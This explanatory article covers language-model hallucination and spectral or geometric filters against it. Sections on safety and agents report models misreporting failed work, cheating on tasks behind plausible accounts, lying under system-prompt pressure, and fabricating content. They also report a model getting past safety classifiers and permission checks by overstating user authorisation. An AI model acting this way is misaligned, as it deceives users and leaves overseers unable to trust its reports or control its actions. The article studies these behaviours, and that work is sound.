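# Hallucination in language models as a safety problem, and whether spectral or geometric filters can suppress it

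## What is a hallucination, and where could a filter act on it?

A language model is a program that continues text one fragment at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models further trained to answer questions and follow instructions. Some of what they write is wrong, and the errors usually read just like the rest. A hallucination is a plausible statement that a model presents as fact even though it is false or unsupported by the material the model was given.

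A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. Several research groups have tried to detect hallucinations from the geometry of those numbers, or to filter hallucinations out before they reach the reader. How well a filter can do this depends on the kind of falsehood it has to remove and where in the computation it acts.

### Factual errors, unfaithful answers and lies

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Each was a factual error, meaning a hallucination that contradicts the world. A hallucination can also be unfaithful, meaning that it contradicts or goes beyond the document, image or prompt the user supplied. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which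 a news article reports that a company missed analysts' expectations and a model's summary says the company exceeded them.

An output can be one kind of hallucination without being the other. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines faithfulness only as consistency with the source, so a summary that adds a true fact missing from the article is unfaithful but correct. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true of the real world but counts as a hallucination when judged against the prompt. Liu and colleagues conclude that calling an output a hallucination requires a reference that fixes what is true, an account of how much of it the model could see, and a rule for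 which source takes precedence in a conflict. The choice of reference matters for filters because one that ties a model closely to a supplied document will also pass on the document's mistakes.

Other researchers define hallucination differently. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, compares answers with the training data or the prompt, so an answer that matches the training data but is now out of date does not count as a hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also separates hallucination from factuality, on the grounds that judging factuality requires an outside authority, while judging hallucination requires only a comparison with the evidence the model should have used. Published hallucination rates may therefore measure different things.

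A lie is different from a hallucination. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, made so that the receiver will accept it as true. They take a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood. They compared those answers with the same models' answers under pressure, for instance when the prompt gave the model a reason to misstate a statistic. Ten models from 2025 or earlier lied in between 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of cases. Across 27 models, more training compute went with more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less honesty (−0.60), so a test of either accuracy or honesty is a poor test of the other.

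The difference between lying and hallucinating matters for filtering, because a lying model still represents the truth somewhere. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, instructed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to lie on questions it otherwise nearly always got right. When they switched off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads (small components, explained below), its rate of false answers fell to about its ordinary hallucination rate.

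Many people dislike the word "hallucination". Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) review the dispute in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* and report that earlier surveys of the literature found no consistent usage. Psychiatrists use the word for a sensory experience without a stimulus, and Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) object in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for false details that a person produces without recognising them as false. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use "confabulation" more narrowly, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of a cancer drug, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, depending only on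 chance. They distinguish such answers from errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them.

A third camp borrows the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that is indifferent to truth. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures this indifference by correlating the probability a model assigns to a statement being true with whether the model asserts it, then subtracting the absolute value of the correlation from 1. Honest error and systematic lying both score near 0, because an honestly mistaken model asserts what it believes and a lying model asserts the opposite. A model whose assertions are unrelated to its beliefs scores near 1. In the paper's shopping scenarios, further training for user satisfaction raised the share of unfounded positive claims about unknown product features from 20.9% to 84.5%,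 while the model's internal estimates of the truth seemed to deteriorate much less. This is encouraging for efforts to read the truth from a model's internal states, at least for this kind of falsehood.

### How a language model writes

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

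Each layer first applies attention, which moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes both steps in detail. An attention head compares the current token with itself and every earlier token, and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. It then adds a weighted mixture of those tokens' information to the current hidden state. The weights form a table with one row per token. For three tokens, the rows might be (1, 0, 0), (0.3, 0.7, 0) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), with zeros because no token draws on later ones. A layer contains many heads, each with its own table. The feed-forward network transforms each hidden state separately and adds the result back in. The large tables of numbers used in these operations are the model's weights. Training sets them,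 and they normally stay fixed afterwards, unlike attention weights, which the model computes afresh for every text.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final hidden state into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If only three tokens were possible, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

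The program then picks a token. It can always take the most probable one, or it can sample, drawing at random according to the probabilities. It adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. Because of sampling, a model asked the same question about a birthday several times can give three different dates.

This procedure does not check claims against the world. The probabilities apply to tokens, and a token can be improbable merely because the same thing can be said in other ways. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which mean the same thing but share no wording.

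### Directions and spectra in two dimensions

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers is a point in 4,096-dimensional space, but two dimensions are enough to show the operations most filters use. Suppose a model's hidden states had only two numbers, and four of its answers left it in the following invented states.

| Hidden state | Answer | Position along (1, 1) | Position along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
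| (2, 1) | correct | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| (−1, −2) | correct | −2.12 | 0.71 |
| (1, 2) | hallucinated | 2.12 | −0.71 |
| (−2, −1) | hallucinated | −2.12 | −0.71 |

A direction is an arrow from the origin, here scaled to length 1, so the arrow towards (1, 1) becomes (0.71, 0.71). We find how far a state lies along this direction by multiplying each of the state's numbers by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. For the state (2, 1), this gives 2.12. The state's projection onto the direction is the part that lies along the arrow, (1.5, 1.5), and the remainder is (0.5, −0.5). A subspace is every point we can reach by scaling and adding a chosen set of directions. In this two-dimensional example, a line through the origin is a subspace. In a real model, a subspace might be built from ten directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

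Covariance describes how the numbers vary together. The four states average to (0, 0), the squares of their first numbers and of their second numbers each average 2.5, and the products of the two numbers average 2, so the covariance matrix has rows (2.5, 2) and (2, 2.5). An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks but keeps on the same line, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. This matrix turns (1, 1) into (4.5, 4.5) and (1, −1) into (0.5, −0.5), so its eigenvalues are 4.5 and 0.5. In a covariance matrix, each eigenvalue measures how widely the states spread along its eigenvector. In an attention table, the eigenvalues are the numbers on the diagonal, which are the weights each token gives to itself, because everything above the diagonal is zero.

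Singular values extend the idea to any matrix, including one that rotates vectors or changes their number of entries from 4,096 to some other count. Each singular value is the factor by which the matrix stretches one of a set of perpendicular input directions. If the same four numbers formed a weight matrix, its singular values would again be 4.5 and 0.5, and it would map the input (2, 1) to (7, 6.5). A spectral edit might set the smaller singular value to zero, on the theory that small ones carry noise, which would change the output to (6.75, 6.75).

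This seemingly minor edit removes the difference between the two numbers, which is all that separates correct answers from hallucinated ones in the table. Both groups have the same positions along the direction with the large eigenvalue. The example was designed to produce this result. A spectrum ranks directions only by the size of their eigenvalues, so in a real model the hallucinations might line up with large eigenvalues, small ones or neither, and only experiment can tell.

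A geometric method can work without the spectrum if it has labelled examples. It could subtract the average correct state, (0.5, −0.5), from the average hallucinated one, (−0.5, 0.5). The result, (−1, 1), points in the direction in which the two groups differ. A direction found on one set of questions may fail on another.

### Four places to act

A filter is any step that blocks, weakens or rewrites part of what a model computes or outputs. It can act on hidden states, weights, logits or the finished text.

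Changing hidden states during generation is called steering. Huan and colleagues wrote 200 pairs of prompts, one asking for a lie and one for the truth, and recorded the differences between the resulting hidden states. They then extracted a main direction v from these differences using principal component analysis, which finds the eigenvectors that have the largest eigenvalues of a covariance matrix. Steering replaces a hidden state h with h + λv, where λ sets the strength and a negative λ pushes away from lying. In the two-dimensional picture, adding (1, −1) to the hallucinated state (1, 2) moves it to (2, 1), where a correct answer lay.

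An edit to the weights happens once, before anyone uses the model, and adds no computation to each answer. It also applies to every prompt, including those the model already handled well.

A filter on the logits acts just before the model chooses a token. Subtracting 2 from the highest of the three logits above makes the second token the most likely, with a probability of about 0.58. Because truth and falsehood are properties of whole claims rather than individual tokens, this helps only if the second token leads to a truer sentence.

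Filters on the finished text can examine whole claims. They can compare an answer with documents or with other answers to the same question, then delete a sentence, rewrite it, or replace it with an abstention (a statement that the model does not know). They need no access to the model's internals, so they also work on commercial models whose weights are secret.

These places resemble the four points at which Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues propose measuring a model's uncertainty: the updates that components add to hidden states, the hidden states themselves, the token probabilities, and the meanings of the answers. Each point depends on the one before, and information can be lost between them. In an illustration with a very small model, all the sampled answers to a mathematics question gave the same wrong result, so their meanings showed no uncertainty, but the hidden state lay near a direction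 associated with uncertainty. However, a point that is useful for measuring uncertainty is not necessarily a good place to intervene.

### From detecting to suppressing

A detector gives each answer a score for how likely it is to be a hallucination. One common kind is the probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states or attention patterns. The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that the detector scores a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one. Suppose two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and three correct ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The hallucinated answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. In the table of hidden states, a detector that used positions along (1, 1) would have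 an AUROC of 0.5, and one that used the other direction, with the sign chosen so that hallucinated answers score higher, would have an AUROC of 1.0.

Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.79 for their detector, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings disagree. This means that, given one wrong answer and one right answer, the detector rates the wrong one as more suspect about four times in five. The figure does not set a threshold for distrusting an answer, and it does not measure how common hallucinations are.

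Both matter once someone acts on the scores. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, and a threshold catches 80% of the hallucinations while wrongly flagging 20% of the correct answers. Withholding every flagged answer removes 40 hallucinations and 190 correct answers. The error rate among the remaining answers falls from 5% to 1.3%, but coverage, the share of questions that still get an answer, drops to 77%, and more than four in five of the withheld answers were correct. A threshold that flags fewer answers would withhold fewer correct ones but let more hallucinations through.

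Besides withholding an answer, a system could revise it against the source, ask the user to clarify, or go over the reasoning again, as Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues note. Each of these responses needs components that the detector lacks, and none is triggered when the detector misses an error. Müller and colleagues point out that methods based on disagreement between answers cannot detect when a model is consistently wrong.

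A direction in the hidden states that detects hallucination might also be used to steer the model away from it. But if the direction correlates with hallucination without causing it, moving the hidden state may change the detector's reading and leave the answer false. Even a direction that does influence the answer can only bring out what the model already represents. Steering could correct a model that lies about a capital city, because the model has the right name available. If DeepSeek-V3 never stored Kalai's birthday, the best that any change to its hidden states could achieve is an abstention.

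## Why is hallucination treated as a safety problem?

A hallucination does harm when someone acts on it. A lawyer may copy an invented precedent into a brief, or an engineer may believe an AI agent's false report that it has finished a job and move on to the next one. Researchers disagree about whether such mistakes belong to AI safety or to ordinary quality control. AI safety is concerned mainly with systems that escape human control or work against their users. The engineer's mistake bears more directly on human control, though it is much less well documented than the lawyer's.

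### Invented cases in court

Courts keep unusually good records of the harm hallucination causes, because judges write down what went wrong. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, collects decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, usually fake citations. The database held about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By April 2026 Charlotin had found 1,352. The vendor Vaquill gives the total on 10 October 2026 as 2,184, of which 1,492 came from the United States. The collection had tripled in a little over nine months, growing by about five decisions a day.

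These numbers do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers draft with AI, and the database misses invented citations that nobody notices. Some of the growth probably reflects wider use of AI and more suspicious judges. Charlotin also includes a few decisions that involve unconfirmed allegations of AI use.

In a January 2026 ruling quoted in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Judge Linda Kevins of the New York State Supreme Court wrote that the opposing party and the court waste time and money on cases that do not exist, and that the judges named on the bogus opinions may suffer in reputation. The invented cases can also outlast the dispute, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how legal databases represent authorities that never existed.

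Language models still hallucinate in specialist legal software. Many legal research tools use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents and gives the results to the model. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading tools of this kind.

Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that lawyers still unwittingly file cases invented by language models, despite standing court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Lawyers have a professional duty to check their citations, and looking up a case takes minutes. If some of them still trust the model, people with less training and no database are unlikely to do better. Court records can't show how common this trust is, because they omit the invented citations that lawyers catch and delete before filing.

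### Invented software packages

Sometimes a computer acts on a model's false statement before anyone reads it. Programmers build software partly from packages, which are ready-made code that they download by name from public registries. A model that writes code may name a package that does not exist. Normally the installation fails and the programmer loses a few minutes. But anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can publish malicious code under one of them and wait for it to be installed. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

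The attack depends on a model repeatedly inventing the same package name, because an attacker can't predict and register a name that changes each time. A detector that looks for disagreement between answers is therefore likely to miss the dangerous names. The risk is greater when an AI agent installs its own packages, because there is no programmer who might notice that a name is odd.

### Agents that misreport their own work

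An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, such as running commands and editing files. Its user often reads only the closing summary. Anthropic tested the honesty of such summaries for the June 2026 system card of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. (A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model. Fable and Mythos are the same model, with stricter safeguards on Fable.) The testers showed the model records of coding sessions with clear failures, such as failing tests or missing features, and presented the sessions as its own work. They then asked for a summary, sometimes adding that the model seemed to have done a great job. They counted a summary as dishonest if it did not tell the user about the failures.

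Earlier Claude models failed this test more than half the time. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, gives the card's figures as 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.6% for Fable 5. These figures don't measure failure rates in everyday use, because Anthropic chose sessions in which the original model had misled the user. The sessions were also shorter than those in which Anthropic has seen similar failures in practice. Anthropic still believes the models' relative performance carries over.

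An example with invented numbers shows the effect on oversight. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 coding sessions and 200 fail. Suppose also that every successful session produces a clean report, and that the rates from the test apply to the failures.

| | At 65.2% (Sonnet 4.6) | At 4.6% (Fable 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed sessions with a clean report | 130 | 9 |
| All clean reports | 930 | 809 |
| Share of clean reports that mislead | 14.0% | 1.1% |
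| Chance that 50 random checks of clean reports find no problem | under 0.1% | 56% |

The newer model produces far fewer misleading reports. But a supervisor who checks 50 of its clean reports will more likely than not find nothing wrong, and may reasonably conclude that the reports can be trusted even though the nine failures remain in the code.

A summary that leaves out a failure is a hallucination only if it also claims success. Agents do make such claims, and they also invent results they had no means of obtaining. Anthropic gave its models 500 prompts that asked them to run code, read a file or query a database, but supplied no tool for doing so. Mythos 5 avoided inventing a result 87% of the time, against 95% for Opus 4.8. Another 500 prompts referred to something missing, such as a file the user had not attached. On these, the figures were 82% and 91%. Anthropic built the first set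 of prompts from ones on which an older model had hallucinated, so that set is harder than ordinary use.

A model's false account can mislead even a reader who is looking for problems. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's November 2026 model on tasks that offered an illegitimate shortcut, and the model seemed to cheat on almost none of them. Where the automatic graders had marked an attempt as cheating, the model's account was so plausible that peralice suspected a bug in the graders. But the model had given numbers slightly different from those in its code, and the difference changed what the solution did. In one of the environments, the model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when peralice began the prompt by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Low rates on recognisable tests may therefore understate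 how often a model cheats, though peralice calls the work very tentative.

An agent can also give false information to a safeguard rather than to a person. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These workarounds, together with even rarer cases in which it launched helper agents with permission checks disabled, made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. The model was trying to finish the user's task. Still, a permission check that relies on the agent's own account of its permissions offers no protection when that account is false.

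### False claims that the model recognises as false

On the MASK benchmark of honesty under pressure, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest than the other Claude models it has released since Mythos Preview. The decline came from cases where the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) steered it towards a falsehood. The model wrote, for example, that the moon landing was faked and that aliens built the pyramids. In its written reasoning, it identified the claim as false, but judged the request "low-harm" and went along with it.

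When a model asserts something false because it was instructed to, the fix has to change how it responds to such instructions. Giving it documents to consult would not help, because its reasoning already contains the correct information. Training it to abstain when it is unsure would not help either, because it is not unsure, and a detector that looks for uncertainty might find none. The right response is hard to specify, because a developer may have a good reason for the instruction, such as a game in which one character believes in conspiracies. However, the person reading the answer usually cannot see the system prompt.

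A false claim matters more when it is about who is giving the advice. In tests of the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic used system prompts to have the model play a named human professional in fields such as fertility counselling, asylum law and addiction recovery. When users asked, usually directly, whether they were talking to a human, the model acknowledged being an AI in 99% of cases. It did so in 58% of cases in a harder set of scenarios, where Anthropic gave firmer instructions to stay in character and made the questions indirect, for instance by having the user ask the supposed professional to verify their credentials.

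A model may also fabricate knowingly without being told to. In one conversation, Mythos 5 described in detail an image it never received. Anthropic examined the conversation with a tool that translates a model's internal states into short phrases, and the tool repeatedly produced phrases describing the content as fabricated. The tool can itself hallucinate, and Anthropic does not treat its output as a reliable reading of what a model is thinking. The case suggests, but does not prove, that the model contained the information needed to catch this fabrication.

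### A reliability fault or misalignment?

Many researchers class hallucination as a reliability fault rather than misalignment. They take misalignment to mean that a system pursues something its developers did not want, whereas a model that invents a birthday is only filling a gap in its knowledge with a plausible date. On this view, better knowledge and better calibration should shrink the problem. Anthropic takes this position on factual errors, which it calls a "knowledge-calibration problem". Dishonest summaries have fallen steeply since Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 makes fewer false claims of completed work than earlier models. Both findings support the expectation of improvement.

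For agents, Anthropic treats a lack of diligence as a potential alignment failure. It concedes that no clear line separates ignoring a mistake from missing it, but argues that ignoring becomes the more likely explanation as models get better at spotting errors. In one of its examples, a script counted people with no recorded age as zero years old. Opus 4.8 corrected the calculation and told the user. Mythos 5 also noticed the zeros and mentioned that they lowered the averages, but it called the practice a "convention" and left it in place. Nothing it wrote was false, but a hurried reader could easily have used the wrong average.

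The direction of an agent's errors is a better guide than what they are called. If its mistakes about its own work were random, it would report failure after a success about as often as success after a failure, and a second check would catch many of the mistakes. Errors that systematically hide bad news are more dangerous, because they remove the information a supervisor needs to step in. The coding test cannot show such a bias, since every session in it contained a failure. Another of Anthropic's tests, in which models came across leaked answers while solving a problem, comes closer. When the system prompt described using the answers as cheating, every Claude model became less likely to mention having used them. Ignorance does not explain the change, because the models had seen the same kind of material with or without that description. When asked directly in a follow-up message, they confessed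 in the vast majority of cases, so a supervisor who suspects something can usually find out by asking.

Higher factual accuracy doesn't always come with less fabrication. Mythos 5 answered more factual questions correctly than Opus 4.8 but invented missing material more often, and Anthropic links both results to a greater tendency to attempt an answer.

A common reply to the optimists is that people stop checking once errors become rare, so the remaining errors do as much harm as before. With the table's invented numbers, this would happen only if people had previously checked almost every report. Suppose a team checked a share of the older model's clean reports, caught every misleading one among them, and stopped checking when it switched to the newer model. It would miss all nine of the newer model's misleading reports. It would have missed fewer than nine with the older model only if it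 had checked more than about 93% of the clean reports.

The court records show that a serious error can get past a trained reader who had a duty to look for it and the means to find it. But we can't tell from them how complacent people become. The number of cases grew while models improved, which is consistent with growing complacency, but it would also have grown if more lawyers had begun using AI and checked its output as often as before.

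The reply is stronger where each error now does more damage. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Engineers who could not feasibly have done such work by hand are unlikely to check it line by line, so they must rely on automated tests and the agent's own account. The same models also formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. That result is easier to trust because a computer can verify each step of a formal proof without relying on the model's account.

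## How often do current models hallucinate, and what do the scores mean?

Claude Fable 5.2 gives wrong answers to about 12% of the questions on a leading test of factual knowledge, but its hallucination rate on the same test is about 57%. The first figure is wrong answers as a share of all questions, and the second is wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly. Other tests count claims, citations or objects in a picture, so a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the test counts.

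### Answering from memory

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched the AA-Omniscience test in November 2025. An AI agent wrote the original 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, according to the company's *AA-Omniscience*. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. For this version, the company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, then added new ones. Models answer each question once, in their own words and without web search. An AI grader compares the response with a reference answer and marks the response correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

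Three scores come from these marks:

- Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions.
- The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that never answers scores 0.
- The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of incorrect, partial and unattempted ones together.

In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Fable 5.2 first, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 at its highest reasoning effort. The difference between them, 12%, is the share of wrong answers. Since 21% of the answers were not correct, the hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%. (Rounding in the published scores means it could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

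Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its net score was at most 64, because it was not among the top three net scores, the lowest of which was 64. At a 4% hallucination rate, the net score is A − 0.04 × (100 − A), where A is the accuracy in percent, so Carbon's accuracy was at most about 65%. It is probably not far below that, because at high effort Carbon led the benchmark in October, before Fable 5.2 came out, as reported in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

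LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion weights, was close behind Carbon, with a rate of 8%. The table compares Fable 5.2 with three others: Carbon at its ceiling, a small model with the same 8% rate and a hypothetical accuracy of 5%, and a model that never answers.

| | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
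| Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% | 13% |
| Carbon, at most | 65% | 1% | 34% | 64 | 4% | 2% |
| Small model (invented accuracy) | 5% | 8% | 87% | −3 | 8% | 60% |
| Silent model | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0% | none given |

The small model has a far lower hallucination rate than Fable 5.2 because it often declines to answer, but most of the answers it does give are wrong. Declining to answer probably explains why the tiny MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate of all, 1%, on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's ranking. Carbon also leaves at least a third of the questions without a full answer, but it seems to choose them well, since it is rarely wrong on the rest.

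Whether Carbon or Fable 5.2 is the better model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score gives right and wrong answers equal weight. On the table's figures, Carbon would overtake Fable 5.2 if a wrong answer had more than about 1.3 times the weight of a right one. Someone checking a drug dose would presumably give wrong answers much more weight than that.

Models have improved a great deal on this test. When it launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) reported that Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Those figures imply net scores of about 0 and −10. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, but most models score lower on version 1.1, so the rise to 67 probably understates the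 progress. Memorised questions don't seem to explain the improvement, since net scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1 differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

### Long answers with citations

Most people who use a chatbot want more than a one-line fact, and many let it search the web. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in conditions closer to this kind of use. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the model's first two responses, another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question, so each conversation has three turns. The model is instructed to cite a source for its factual claims.

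An AI judge then extracts individual claims, searches for the cited sources and reads them in full where it can, including PDFs. A claim counts as hallucinated, even if it is true, when the reference is wrong or the source does not support the claim. For programming, the judge looks for invented packages, imports and functions, and a single one makes the whole response count as hallucinated.

| | Average over the four fields | Research questions: wrong reference | Research questions: unsupported content |
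|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2% | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 38.2% | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Web search removed most of the wrong references, but models still often cited a real paper for something it did not contain. Fan and colleagues suggest this happens because titles appear all over the web, while a paper's details appear mainly in its full text, which the models often could not open. But GPT-5.2 Thinking did slightly worse with search on legal questions (35.6% with search, 33.5% without), as did Opus 4.5 on programming (29.0% with, 25.7% without).

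Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first response reappeared later in the conversation. In programming, the rate fell in later turns, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower.

These models date from 2025. Within the GPT and Claude families, the newer or larger models hallucinated less, so current models would probably do better. The questions are also deliberately hard. On SimpleQA, an older set of short factual questions, GPT-5 with web search reached 95.1% accuracy, close to the limit set by errors in the test itself.

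In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some real but obscure and others made up. Models tended to abstain on the made-up items and hallucinate on the real ones. A test that relies on made-up items may therefore make a model or filter look safer than it is.

### Have invented references disappeared?

In late 2026 Owen Queen of Stanford University and a colleague tested whether well-known flaws of language models still exist. They chose 50 widely cited behaviours from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025, and gave the original prompts to 20 models released from mid-2024 onwards. Nearly half had practically vanished in newer models, after about 16 months on average. The newest models hardly ever invented references, according to Gubailovsky's Russian news report on the study, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки,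 но льстят всё больше*. Three flaws had grown worse, including a tendency to agree with the user.

This seems inconsistent with HalluHard, and even more so with the scientific literature. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of the citations added in 2025 were hallucinated. But that count reflects the models people were using in 2025. It also depends on how many people use AI to write, so it can rise even as models improve.

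Fan and colleagues looked for obscure material for HalluHard, whereas Queen and his colleague reused published prompts in the Stanford study, which developers have had time to learn from. The two studies also differ in what they measure, and a reference can be real while the claim attached to it is false. With web search, even the 2025 models in HalluHard got only about 7% of references wrong on research questions, but 30% to 52% of claims failed on content. AA-Omniscience has no references, because models answer from memory.

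The hallucinations that are easiest for a filter to catch are therefore becoming rare. A program can look up whether a paper exists, but checking whether a cited page supports a claim requires a person or model that can understand both the page and the claim.

### The older tests behind most filter studies

Studies of spectral and geometric filters mostly use older tests, which are free, quick to score and suited to small open models whose hidden states researchers can access.

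TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021, has 817 questions that invite a common misconception, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. In the multiple-choice version, the score called MC1 is the share of questions on which the model gives the best true answer a higher probability than any false one. MC2 is the share of the probability given to the listed answers that falls on true ones. Neither score requires the model to write anything. When models do write their own answers, "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so careful studies also report how many answers are informative. The questions have been public for years and are probably in training data. The answer choices also contain clues. In 2025 Alexander Turner and Mark Kurzeja got nearly 80% right with simple rules that ignored the question. A higher TruthfulQA score may reflect better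 resistance to popular myths, or only better use of clues in the wording of the options. It is weak evidence of how a model handles facts it can't recall, such as a person's birthday.

HaluEval (2023) contains 35,000 examples. In 30,000 of them, a correct answer, dialogue reply or summary is paired with a false one that ChatGPT was instructed to write. A detector can do well by recognising the style of the false text. In the question-answering part, for instance, the correct answer is often a few words long and the false one is a full sentence. The examples are also a problem for probes, because the model under study reads text that ChatGPT wrote, and its hidden states may differ from those it has when it makes its own mistakes.

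TriviaQA (2017) avoids that problem because the model produces its own answers. Quiz enthusiasts wrote its questions, of which there are about 95,000. Scoring usually matches the answer against a list of accepted spellings, which marks some correct answers wrong. Some reference answers are out of date, and quiz questions favour well-known facts.

For vision-language models, which take images as well as text, the usual tests are CHAIR and POPE. Both generally use photographs from COCO, a collection in which people labelled 80 kinds of object. CHAIR (2018) measures hallucinated objects in descriptions, either as a share of all the objects mentioned or as the share of descriptions with at least one. If a photograph shows a dog and a frisbee on a lawn, a description that mentions a dog, a frisbee and a bench scores one in three, while one that mentions only the dog scores a perfect zero. A filter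 can therefore improve its CHAIR score by making descriptions shorter. CHAIR also doesn't count errors outside the 80 categories, such as a wrong colour or a misread sign.

POPE (2023) replaces descriptions with yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. Half of the correct answers are "yes". In the hardest version, the absent objects often appear alongside objects in the picture, such as a fork beside a plate. Some models answer "yes" to almost everything, and a filter that merely makes them answer "no" more often can raise the score. POPE's COCO labels also omit some objects that are in the pictures. When Yannic Neuhaus and Matthias Hein corrected the labels in 2025, the ranking of models changed.

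### How reliable are AI judges?

Open-ended answers need a judge, and human judges are slow. In Fan and colleagues' check of HalluHard, two postgraduate students took about ten hours to extract and mark just over 120 claims from ten responses. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of judgements about content. The AI judge matched their consensus on 87.9% of content judgements and on 97.0% of judgements about whether the reference was right. A commercial search agent from OpenAI matched it on 84.9% of content judgements, but the sample is so small that the gap between the two AI judges is only about four claims.

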